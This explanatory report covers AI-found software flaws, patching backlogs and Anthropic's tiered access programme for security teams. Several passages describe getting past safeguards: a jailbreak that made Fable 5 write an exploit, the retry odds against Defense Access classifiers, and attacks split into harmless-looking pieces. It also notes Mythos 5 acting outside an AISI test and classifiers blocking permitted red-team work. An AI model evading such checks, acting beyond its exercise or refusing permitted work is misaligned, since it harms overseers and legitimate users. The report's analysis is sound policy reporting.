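| Report it privately | Drafting the report and looking for existing fixes | Someone at the project who has time to read it |
| Write and test a patch | Suggesting the change and writing tests | Maintainers who judge whether the change breaks something users rely on |
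| Release the patch | Adapting it to older versions of the software | Maintainers who approve the release and decide whether to publish an advisory |
| Install the patch | Finding products that still contain the old version | Device makers who ship an update, and owners who install it |

For a library like wolfSSL, the last step, getting the fix onto devices, may take the longest. Each company that builds the library into a device has to test the new version with its other software and send out an update. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched on its dashboard once the maintainers release a fix, but warns that this doesn't guarantee that many people have installed it.

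In hospitals and power stations, installation can take months or years. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), in *AI Discovery Outpaces Open Source Patching Capacity*, attributes this to safety certification and the high cost of shutting equipment down. Attackers, meanwhile, have become much faster. The Alliance puts the median time from the disclosure of a flaw to a working exploit at 771 days in 2018 and only hours in recent years. (It also states that attackers exploit 28.3% of CVEs within a day of disclosure. This is hard to square with VulnCheck's finding that they had exploited only 2 of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, so the figure probably covers only flaws that attackers use at all.)

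The early steps have delays too. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of those had gone to maintainers by that route. Some of the others were duplicates, but many were still waiting to be reported. Delay can make a report pointless. Garrity found 18 flaws that were patched before Anthropic told the maintainers about them.

### How many reported flaws have patches?

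By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97 of the flaws (6.1%), according to the dashboard text that Coopersmith quoted. Anthropic's update from the same day lists patches for 75 of an estimated 530 flaws rated high or critical (14%). That leaves 22 patches for the 1,066 less serious flaws (2%), so maintainers seem to have started with the most serious ones.

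| | 22 May | Late August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,560 | 5,087 |
| Flaws with a known patch | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Share with a known patch | 6.1% | About 16% | 12.4% |
| Flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | About 2,140 | 4,458 |

The August column is the least certain. Its number of reports comes from Garrity's estimate that 9.8% of 26,153 findings had reached a maintainer. Garrity also found that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, while the detailed ledger behind it listed only 202. If the ledger was right, about 8% of reported flaws had been patched as of August.

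These percentages are lower than the share of flaws that maintainers will eventually fix, because some reports are always too recent to have led to a patch. If Anthropic reported ten flaws a day and maintainers fixed every one exactly 60 days later, about 600 reported flaws would be unpatched at any time after the first 60 days.

| Days since the first report | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
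| 45 | 450 | 0 | 0% |
| 90 | 900 | 300 | 33% |
| 180 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 67% |

In this example, maintainers fix everything, but the rate is only 67% after half a year. The rate can even fall if reports start arriving faster. That probably explains the drop between August and November, when the number of reports roughly doubled.

Anthropic made the same point in May, when many of its reports were still early in the 90-day secrecy period. By November the secrecy period explained much less, because the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May were at least 164 days old. Even if all 629 known patches had been for those flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them, and some of the patches were surely for later reports. The true share could be somewhat higher if Anthropic has missed patches released without an advisory, or if some of the 1,596 were duplicates.

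Anthropic also wrote that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably includes only flaws that already have a patch, so it would leave out a flaw that has gone five months without one.

Maintainers had responded to most of the reports by November (3,635 of 5,087), but at least 3,006 of the flaws they responded to had no known patch. Some of these may never need one, because 3,225 of the reports went out without an outside check and may include false alarms. In other cases, a maintainer may agree that the bug is real but see no realistic way to attack it.

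Companies that repair their own code patch flaws much faster than open-source maintainers. Claude Security customers patched about 100 flaws a day in the product's first three weeks, while open-source maintainers patched about three of Anthropic's reported flaws a day between May and November. Anthropic says this is because companies can change their own code directly, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. Large software vendors have also sped up. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, which gave its customers more to install.

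This is good news for the companies that the August expansion reached, as long as the flaw is in code they wrote. A flaw in an open-source library inside their product is harder to deal with. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that Anthropic itself discovers, so a customer who finds one with Claude Security presumably has to report it themselves. If fifty customers scan the same library, its maintainers could get fifty reports of one flaw, or none if every customer fixes its own copy without reporting the problem.

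### Too many reports for maintainers

By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. They were already dealing with large numbers of AI-generated reports from other people, many of them worthless. FFmpeg's maintainers called such reports "CVE slop". According to the Cloud Security Alliance, curl ended its public bug bounty, which paid people for reporting flaws, after unverified AI submissions overwhelmed its reviewers.

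Anthropic wrote in October that maintainers had gone from receiving mostly slop to receiving high-quality reports, and Stenberg's assessment of curl's November scan supports this. Better reports may not reduce maintainers' work, though, because a correct report may take days of repairs and testing, while a maintainer can close a nonsensical one in a minute.

TNW reported that from 11 September the EU's Cyber Resilience Act would require open-source stewards, the organisations that support open-source projects, to report actively exploited flaws. Stewards are exempt from penalties, but the reporting still adds to their workload.

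According to its notes on the dashboard, Anthropic now considers a maintainer's existing workload, as well as the severity of the flaw, when it decides whom to contact. Reporting flaws more slowly gives maintainers time, but it doesn't slow attackers down. On 2 November, 4,458 reported flaws had no known patch. If open-weight models were reaching Mythos Preview's level at about that time, as their usual lag suggests, attackers could soon have started finding the serious ones themselves.

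### Akrites and Gold Eagle

Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 June, is meant to reduce the work each flaw creates. Companies that find flaws in the same project have often worked separately, sent duplicate reports and sometimes shipped conflicting patches. Akrites gives them a shared response team and a single process for private disclosure. If several companies found the wolfSSL flaw, the project's maintainers would ideally get one confirmed report with a tested fix.

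Akrites' founding members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. They contribute engineers and security expertise as well as money, which matters because reviewing patches takes people. Fixes go back to the original project on its maintainers' terms. If an important project has no active maintainer, Akrites takes on the job as a last resort, so that someone can act on reports of flaws.

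Akrites also plans to help operators of critical infrastructure install patches. Pat Opet, JPMorganChase's security chief, wants the effort to measure success "in patch deployment, not patch publication". That would be a better measure than the dashboard's, but much harder to collect because nobody has a list of every device that contains a given library.

SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) describes Athena, a group similar to Akrites. It is a coalition of two dozen companies led by the software security firm Chainguard, which is also a founding member of Akrites. Athena combines duplicate reports and sends them to maintainers in batches. By late June it had processed more than 20,000 findings and developed over 2,000 patches for 500 projects. That patch count isn't comparable to the 629 on Anthropic's dashboard, because Anthropic counts patches that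 maintainers have released and Athena counts patches it has developed. Athena and Akrites could duplicate each other's work if they don't share their lists.

The White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July to collect vulnerability findings from government and industry, decide which flaws are most urgent and coordinate repairs. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that it involves CISA, the Treasury and the Defense Department, and that Anthropic was expected to take part.

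Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and doesn't direct companies to fix flaws. At launch, the administration hadn't said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. The second omission is serious because a central list of unpatched flaws would be extremely valuable to a foreign intelligence service. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown, although the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That would still be useful because Claude rates so many flaws as urgent.

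### What can $35 million in credits buy?

Coordination can remove duplicates, but somebody still has to write the patches. The Defender Advantage Fund is for organisations that help maintainers write them, and Anthropic plans to support three kinds of work.

One use of the credits is patching live vulnerabilities in widely used projects. A recipient could take flaws from the backlog, have Claude draft the patches and tests, and send maintainers changes that need only a review. Another is automating scans and repairs in ways other projects can copy, so one grant could also help projects that receive no credits.

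The fund will also support more ambitious redesigns that make software resistant to whole classes of attack. About two thirds of the CVEs listed on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors, like the one in the X-ray program. Rewriting a program in a memory-safe language such as Rust would prevent most of them. A rewrite takes far longer than a patch, but it would spare maintainers many future reports.

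Starting with a few large pilot grants seems sensible, because nobody has yet shown how to clear a backlog like this. But it means most projects will have to wait, or benefit indirectly from what the first recipients build.

In August, Anthropic promised details of those recipients "in the coming weeks". Fifteen weeks later, it doesn't appear to have named any. Anthropic's *Security* news page lists the October launch of the Cyber Mission and a statement on cryptography from 2 December, but no announcement of grants. The grants may have been announced elsewhere, since Anthropic announced the fund itself on a different site. If pilot work has begun, there is no public record of what it has fixed.

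At the Mythos 5.2 prices used earlier, $35 million would pay for 350,000 light scans at $100 each, or about 19,000 heavy ones. Few people need that many scans while thousands of known flaws remain unpatched. The credits are more useful for repairs. Claude could sort a maintainer's incoming reports, spot duplicates, suggest a patch, write tests and adapt the fix for older versions.

A volunteer with a full-time job would still have to check the result in their spare time. The credits can't pay for that time or for a second maintainer. The same $35 million in cash would pay for 350,000 hours of work at $100 an hour, or about 175 engineers for a year. Volunteers may not receive the credits directly, because the grants go to organisations that help them.

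Earlier funding came as money.

| Amount | Announced | Form | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12.5 million | March 2026 | Grants | Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI | Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation |
| $4 million | April 2026 | Donations | Anthropic | $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation |
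| $35 million | August 2026 | Claude credits | Anthropic | Organisations that help maintainers, with none named so far |

Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation are both part of the Linux Foundation. Alpha-Omega pays for security audits and places experts in open-source communities. When the Linux Foundation (2026) announced the $12.5 million, Alpha-Omega had made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million in total, so the new money was a large increase. (The first two rows of the table may overlap, since Anthropic contributed to both and they share recipients.)

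The August fund is almost nine times as large as Anthropic's $4 million in donations, but the donations can pay a person's salary. A small cash grant could easily be worth more than many credits to a project with one overworked maintainer. Credits could be more useful to a foundation that already employs security engineers, because they could make each engineer far more productive.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, said in the March announcement that grant funding alone would not solve the problem AI tools were causing for open-source security teams. He added that the Open Source Security Foundation, which helps manage the funding, had the resources to support projects that help overworked maintainers sort and process AI-generated reports.

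### What Anthropic added in October

Anthropic launched the Cyber Mission on 8 October, six months after Glasswing began and seven weeks after the August expansion. The long-term programme starts with open-source software and critical infrastructure. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, described it as a move beyond giving defenders access to models. In the launch post, Anthropic admitted that although Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities, "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

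The main addition for open-source projects was OSS Scanner, the free service that curl used in November. Projects that sign up get regular scans from Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic built the service because human review was delaying its own reports. By October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000 of them.

OSS Scanner avoids that queue by sending its reports to maintainers without a human check (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Maintainers hear about flaws sooner but have to check the reports themselves. The service also helps them prioritise fixes, according to *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026), but the scanner tends to label ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities, which could make prioritising harder.

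For curl, where nearly all the findings pointed to something wrong in the code, this was probably a good trade. A lone volunteer might struggle with a list of 45 findings that curl's experienced team could handle. The service is opt-in, so it at least doesn't send reports to people who never asked for them. But a project with no active maintainer has nobody to sign it up, so the service will miss some of the projects that need help most. Akrites could fill part of this gap by acting as maintainer for these projects.

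The Critical Infrastructure Defense Program addresses cases where patches exist but operators can't easily install them. It starts with operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and railway signals. Eleven companies joined at launch. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) names CrowdStrike, Hitachi and PwC among them, and quotes a warning that operational technology is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

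That may be why the programme sends engineers as well as models. A water company that can't install a patch until its next planned shutdown needs other protection in the meantime. It could separate the vulnerable machine from the rest of the network, limit who can log in to it and check its logs for signs of an attack. An engineer who knows the plant can set this up without interrupting the water supply.

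## How does a security team get direct access, and what stays blocked?

An engineer who has to protect an unpatched machine until the next shutdown often needs to prompt the model directly, because a list of findings doesn't answer questions such as whether an attacker could reach the machine from the office network. In August 2026, only Glasswing partners could do that with Mythos 5. Since 6 October, anyone with a paid Claude plan, including people who work alone, has been able to apply for direct access to a Mythos model.

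### The programme in August

The CVP that Anthropic recommended to security teams on 21 August was free and had only one level, which lifted the blocks on dual-use work for Opus and Sonnet. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email that the company Fintable received on 2 September, gives basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work as examples of what Anthropic would stop blocking. (A red team attacks its own organisation's systems, with permission, to test the defences.)

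Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two business days. In July it didn't offer the programme through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, two cloud services through which companies use Claude. Each approval covered only one organisation's account, so a tester approved at work would still run into the blocks on a personal account.

### What arrived on 6 October

In August, Anthropic promised looser blocks and access to Mythos, and it delivered both six and a half weeks later. Mythos 5.1 had replaced Mythos 5 by then, so the new programme started with Mythos 5.1. It has since added Mythos 5.2.

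*Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the expansion also merged the CVP with Project Glasswing. The program now has three tiers, which all include Mythos but differ in how much of the blocking Anthropic removes. Glasswing partners move to the highest tier and don't need new approval for the models they already use.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
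|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking that reported flaws are real | Penetration testing, simulated attacks, writing exploits and other attack tools | Attack tests on critical infrastructure, research into the most dangerous techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Penetration-testing firms, in-house and government red teams | Organisations with authority to test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers |
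| Claude plans | Any paid plan | Enterprise or API | Enterprise or API |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Required security | Multi-factor login, API keys replaced every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing connections, background checks | The same as Red Team, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
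| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops responding), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. Some of these activities can be legitimate, such as when a company hires testers to find out whether its website would survive a flood of traffic, but the ban presumably covers that too. The programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so a member who asks about dangerous biology gets the same blocks as everyone else.

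Anthropic kept its promise of fewer blocks on Opus and Sonnet for organisations that get Red Team Access. Whether it did so for others is less clear, because Defense Access doesn't include penetration testing, which the September email to Fintable did. A newcomer with Defense Access may therefore be able to do less with Opus 5.5 than Fintable could with Opus 5 a month earlier. Anthropic says people already in the programme keep their old terms for the older models.

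### What the security requirements protect against

Most of the requirements make it harder to use a stolen account. With multi-factor login, a thief needs more than a password. An API key is a long code that lets a program use Claude. Anyone who copies a key can use it too, but only until it expires, which happens within a week.

From 15 December 2026, Defense Access members will need phishing-resistant login, such as a physical security key that doesn't work on a fake login page, and will have to stop using long-lived API keys. Anthropic recommends replacing those keys with Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity through a service the company already trusts and receives a credential that soon expires. A large company may already do this, but a small supplier with an API key written into a script will have to change the script before the deadline.

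Anthropic's instructions on keys for the two higher tiers are slightly inconsistent. The preparation list includes replacing keys every seven days, but the set-up steps for Claude Console, the website where developers manage their access, require administrators to turn keys off. Applicants should probably plan to work without keys.

Limits on outgoing connections also help when nobody has stolen anything. In AISI tests, for example, Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise even though the people with direct access were legitimate users. According to Anthropic, AISI has since stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

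A red team that gives Mythos a target and an open internet connection is in much the same position. A network that lets the model reach only the systems it is supposed to test would keep it off public websites, but Defense Access doesn't require one. The blocks that remain under Defense Access should stop most attacks, but a hospital or a small supplier would still be wise to limit what the model can reach.

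### Three applicants

**A hospital's security team** should apply for Defense Access. It covers most of the team's work, such as working out what a suspicious program on a nurse's computer was built to do, or whether a reported flaw in the booking system is real. Running critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify an organisation for Specialized Access, and Anthropic expects the lowest tier to serve most operators well.

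The hospital has to give its legal name, address and registration number, describe its security work and attest to the required controls. On Claude's Team plan, approval applies to every user, so the blocks would also loosen for accounting staff. On the Enterprise plan, an administrator can limit access to the security team.

To have its network attacked as a test, the hospital can apply for Red Team Access only if it has its own red team. It would need proof of an established security programme (such as a recognised certificate), evidence of the testers' skill, a listing in its sector's registry, and confirmation that somebody with authority approves each test in advance. If the hospital hires outside testers, the testing firm has to apply itself.

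**An independent bug hunter** can get only Defense Access. The application requires a physical photo ID and may require a live selfie. Pogorelec reports that individual researchers also need a record of reporting vulnerabilities. Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently, so a public bug bounty profile helps, but a screenshot or a LinkedIn page usually isn't enough.

Once approved, the bug hunter can prompt Mythos on a Pro plan but has to buy usage credits for it. Max and Ultra subscribers can use up to half of their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable combined. Looking for flaws under a company's bug bounty rules counts as the hunter's own work, so it needs no further approval.

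The limits are harder to define once a bug hunter has found a flaw. Defense Access covers checking that the flaw is real, but developing an exploit falls under Red Team Access, and exploiting a flaw is often the most convincing way to check it. Bug hunters will therefore constantly work near the boundary between the two, and the classifiers will determine what is allowed in many cases.

An individual might get around this by forming a company. A testing firm can support its application for Red Team Access with a single recent CVE credit in its own name, which an experienced bug hunter could probably get. The firm would also need an Enterprise or API account and all the security controls, and meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee approval. Still, it seems odd that a one-person company might qualify when the same person could not qualify as an individual.

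**A penetration-testing firm that serves clients** needs two approvals, one of which is for Red Team Access. Instead of a CVE credit, the firm can show an accreditation from a body such as CREST, full membership of FIRST (an international association of security teams), or authority to issue CVE numbers. If a smaller firm has none of these, it needs at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and recent evidence of a job it did. Firms that work mainly for the military, intelligence agencies or the police can expect a more cautious review.

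The other approval covers work on clients' systems. The firm can apply for approval of a service once it has any tier, and it should have Defense Access within days, while the longer review continues. A service that depends on Red Team Access would presumably still have to wait for the decision on that tier.

Even then, the firm has to stay within the limit of 75 people, which includes every administrator of its Console organisation. If it goes over, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. A firm with 74 testers and three administrators who don't test anything would have to leave two people out. If a client runs a power grid and wants its control systems tested, the firm may need Specialized Access, for which Anthropic's review also involves the US government.

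### How much do the tiers block?

Anthropic tested the tiers on Opus 5.5 with CyScenarioBench, the test in which a model has to plan and carry out a complete attack. The model tried each of ten challenges five times under each set of safeguards. Pogorelec reports the results without the CVP and under Defense Access. *Anthropic открыла три уровня доступа к сильнейшим кибервозможностям Claude* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security site, adds the results for Red Team Access.

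| Safeguards | Blocked | Succeeded | Failed without a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CVP membership | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 | 16 |

Antipov gives no result for Specialized Access, the higher tier. The test could hardly have shown a difference, because nothing in it was blocked under Red Team Access.

The protection for ordinary users looks strong. The classifiers stopped every attempt at the first prompt, before the model did any of the work. That is better than Fable 5's result on ExploitBench in June, when blocks came after 27 turns on average. But the two tests are different, and a real attacker would try to disguise a request that a test states openly.

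Defense Access blocks attacks less reliably. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 4 of 50 attempts (8%), compared with 34 of 50 with no blocks, so the Defense classifiers probably stopped about 30 attacks that would otherwise have worked. With so few trials, the true success rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 19%. The four successes might also all have come from one challenge that the classifiers don't detect. In that case, the risk would be much higher for that kind of attack and close to zero for the rest.

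A user can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 34% over five attempts and 57% over ten. But nine blocked attacks in a row would look suspicious to anyone who reviewed the account, and Anthropic can withdraw access at any time. The safety of Defense Access therefore depends on both how many attempts Anthropic blocks and whether it notices repeated ones.

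For Red Team Access, the same test measures usefulness, because an authorised tester wants the attack to work. It worked 68% of the time with no interruptions. The other 16 attempts failed for reasons other than a block, probably because the model wasn't good enough. But removing the blocks removes most of the protection, which is why Anthropic asks these applicants for much more evidence. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic still blocks them in real time from actions such as deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems. CyScenarioBench doesn't measure how well those blocks work.

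The model's own refusals may not prevent much misuse when the classifiers are off. According to the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic tested the model as an agent without its usual extra safeguards. It helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. This would make it more useful to an honest red team, but also to a thief who got into the team's account.

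The test provides very little evidence about whether Defense Access is useful to defenders. That tier doesn't permit a complete network attack, so the 46 blocks were correct and don't mean that a hospital would have 92% of its requests refused. Measuring how often the classifiers block permitted work would require giving the model permitted tasks, such as reverse-engineering malware or confirming a reported flaw, and counting the blocks.

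### When legitimate work gets blocked

First-hand accounts of such blocks go back to the first weeks of the programme. In the post *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a red-teamer describes running into the new restrictions in April after asking Claude Code to help look for patterns. The red-teamer points out that AI agents make a red team much faster at research and at writing test exploits, so a block slows the team down.

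In the second account, which AppSec Santa (2026) published in late May, Claude blocked a researcher in the morning and Anthropic approved the researcher for the CVP the same afternoon. The researcher described the system as blind at first contact and "identity-aware after verification". The classifier hasn't exactly made a mistake in cases like this, since an attacker could have sent the same request.

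Two accounts are too few to show how common the problem is, but Anthropic has acknowledged it. In July, it wrote that it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and that approved users might still have legitimate work blocked. It offered an appeal form and said it was working to reduce both kinds of error. The current rules contain a similar warning for all three tiers. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

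For people outside the programme, the blocks loosened in July and then tightened again. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to trigger about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Opus 5 could search source code for vulnerabilities, but Anthropic still blocked penetration testing, writing exploits and looking for flaws in compiled programs. That last restriction affects anyone checking purchased software, since suppliers often don't provide the source code. A hospital, for example, would have needed the CVP to examine the program inside an infusion pump.

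Opus 5.5 followed in September with the same policy on what to block, but Anthropic chose what it called a "temporarily wider safety margin" against attempts to trick the classifiers while it worked on reducing false alarms. With a wider margin, the classifiers block more requests that only resemble forbidden ones. Anthropic knowingly accepted more interruptions for honest users to make the model harder to misuse, and relied on the CVP to help the professionals among them.

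Some blocks that members complain about may come from incomplete account setup. On Enterprise and Console accounts, approved members get access only after an administrator assigns it to a role or a workspace, and on Enterprise the built-in roles don't work. A tester whose administrator has missed this step would get the same refusals as before and might well blame the classifier.

### What Anthropic keeps, and for how long

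Members normally have to let Anthropic store what they send to Claude and its responses. For Mythos and Fable models, the minimum is 30 days, after which Anthropic normally deletes the data. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. For example, someone could split a request for an attack into twenty harmless-looking pieces, and a classifier that judged each piece separately might pass them all.

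This is awkward for security teams, because their prompts can reveal the company's weak points. When the policy began in June, it overrode any agreement not to store a company's data, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned. Forrester also summarised Anthropic's assurances that it doesn't train new models on the data, uses them only for safety, and logs every time a person looks at them. Individual subscribers saw no change, since Anthropic already stored their conversations.

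Anthropic revised its data retention policy for businesses after they objected, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Under the replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a company can keep the stored data in its own cloud account while Anthropic's automated monitoring continues. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that customers will also be able to manage their own encryption keys and choose fully automated review. Anthropic charges nothing for this, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage. Wells Fargo's security chief said the industry needed these safeguards and had helped shape them.

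Anthropic planned to phase in the system from the autumn, and it was still not generally available in early December. In the meantime, some organisations have a temporary exemption that lets them use Mythos or Fable, and the CVP, for internal work with no stored data.

The delay matters most to Amazon Bedrock customers. The CVP normally requires that people can review what the automated systems flag. Bedrock doesn't yet support this, so for now only Bedrock customers with an exemption can join. A company that keeps all its systems on Amazon's cloud can instead use Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service that supports every tier. After approval, the company may have to wait about five business days for Mythos itself.

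The exemption leaves a gap in the protection. A red team without stored data has few real-time blocks, and if someone took over its account, Anthropic would have much less to examine afterwards. Anthropic's automated enforcement still applies to live traffic, but it can't reconstruct an attack split over several weeks, which is the kind of misuse Anthropic gave as its reason for storing data. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards should close most of this gap, because the records would exist even though the customer holds them. How well it does so for customers who choose fully automated review will depend on Anthropic's monitors, and the PyPI case exposed a weakness in one of them.

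## Who decides which defenders get the strongest models?

Anthropic checks applicants and can withdraw access at any time, but US officials also help decide who gets Mythos. They have done so since June 2026, when a government order led Anthropic to cut off all customers' access to its two newest models.

### The June suspension

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls usually stop a technology from leaving the country, but they can also stop a company from sharing it with foreigners inside the country, so the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Because Anthropic couldn't check nationality, American customers lost both models too, though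 older Claude models stayed available.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood it to be about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Anthropic later traced the concern to a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business was a Glasswing launch partner. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the administration feared hostile actors could do the same. *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) mentions concern about military intelligence users in China and Russia.

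Anthropic replied that the technique gave an attacker nothing new. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws when Anthropic repeated the work with them, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but its claim is specific enough for Amazon or the government to check.

The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users had no cyber classifiers to get around. Officials may have objected to foreigners having that model at all, or they may have treated the two models as one product because both releases share weights.

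Anthropic and the government were already at odds when the dispute began. In March the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Wingrove and Metz reported that co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the talks, while chief executive Dario Amodei took a hands-off role to reduce friction.

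| Date in 2026 | Event | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch | The public | Glasswing partners that upgraded from Preview |
| 12 June | Export-control directive | None | None |
| 26 June | First approval | None | More than 100 US companies and agencies |
| 1 July | Day after the controls ended | The public | The approved US organisations |
| 10 September | European Commission confirms access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | The public | ENISA as well |

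The restricted model therefore came back before the public one, presumably because the government could approve its users by name. Park (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Clears Anthropic’s Mythos AI for 100+ US Orgs* that the approval included the approved organisations' non-American staff, whom the original order would have barred.

Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter of 30 June, in which he wrote that exporting either model "no longer required" a licence. Although the legal ban had ended, Anthropic was still consulting officials before restoring Mythos 5 to its other partners.

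### What the government still decides

Officials had tried to influence the list of partners before the suspension. The newsletter Natural 20, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the White House opposed a plan to add about 70 organisations to the first 50 because it had security concerns and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve more users without slowing the government's access. Anthropic denied that computing power was the obstacle. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations, about twice as many as in that plan, after what it called several weeks of close collaboration with the government and others. Neither Anthropic nor the White House has explained what changed.

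After the suspension, Anthropic promised the government early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, staff and computing power for testing them, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how bad a jailbreak is. The draft scale has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already available
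- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can find or obtain it

Amazon's finding would probably score low on the first, if Anthropic's tests with weaker models were right. A shared scale might have prevented the shutdown, but only if the government had agreed to act on the score.

None of this is law. Anthropic says that it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute, and that the June order didn't meet that standard. Without such a process, a company may find even an informal request hard to refuse. Bove pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to go public, and that investors would worry about a government that could switch off the company's models.

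Since October, the government's role has been most visible in Specialized Access, the top tier of the CVP. Anthropic reviews every application for it "in collaboration with the US government", and Reuters reported that the two vet each member together. Neither has published what the officials look at or whether they can veto an applicant. A company that Anthropic turns down may not know who objected, which makes it hard to fix the problem and reapply. The rules for the two lower tiers mention no government review, so most applicants probably need only Anthropic's approval.

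The criteria for Glasswing were much vaguer than the current rules. A maker of hospital software might qualify because of the damage an attack could do, but that doesn't explain why Glasswing included one such maker and not its competitor. Under the October rules, a company can at least see before applying what evidence it needs.

### Defenders outside the United States

The June expansion included organisations in more than 15 countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA were among them. ENISA, though, did not get the model until long after the announcement.

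European officials had been asking for access to Mythos since the spring. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded it after learning that the model had found flaws in systems their banks and governments used every day. No European institution could see those findings. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson then said that the EU's AI Office would ensure it had access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August.

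Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May, and Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* on 10 September that the agency had it. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* describes months of wrangling over the nature and scope of that access, as well as the export controls. The controls lasted only 18 days, so they can't account for most of the delay.

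ENISA got access 93 days after Mythos 5 came out. If open-weight models take six to seven months to catch up, ENISA missed about half of the time before attackers could download an equally strong model. It also didn't get Mythos 5.1, which was already out. Techzine cites an insider who said the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the first bodies outside the US to test Mythos, didn't get 5.1 either.

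By then ENISA had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and was testing GPT-6 Astra, as The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported. So both American companies could supply a European agency once the controls were gone, but Anthropic took longer to agree terms.

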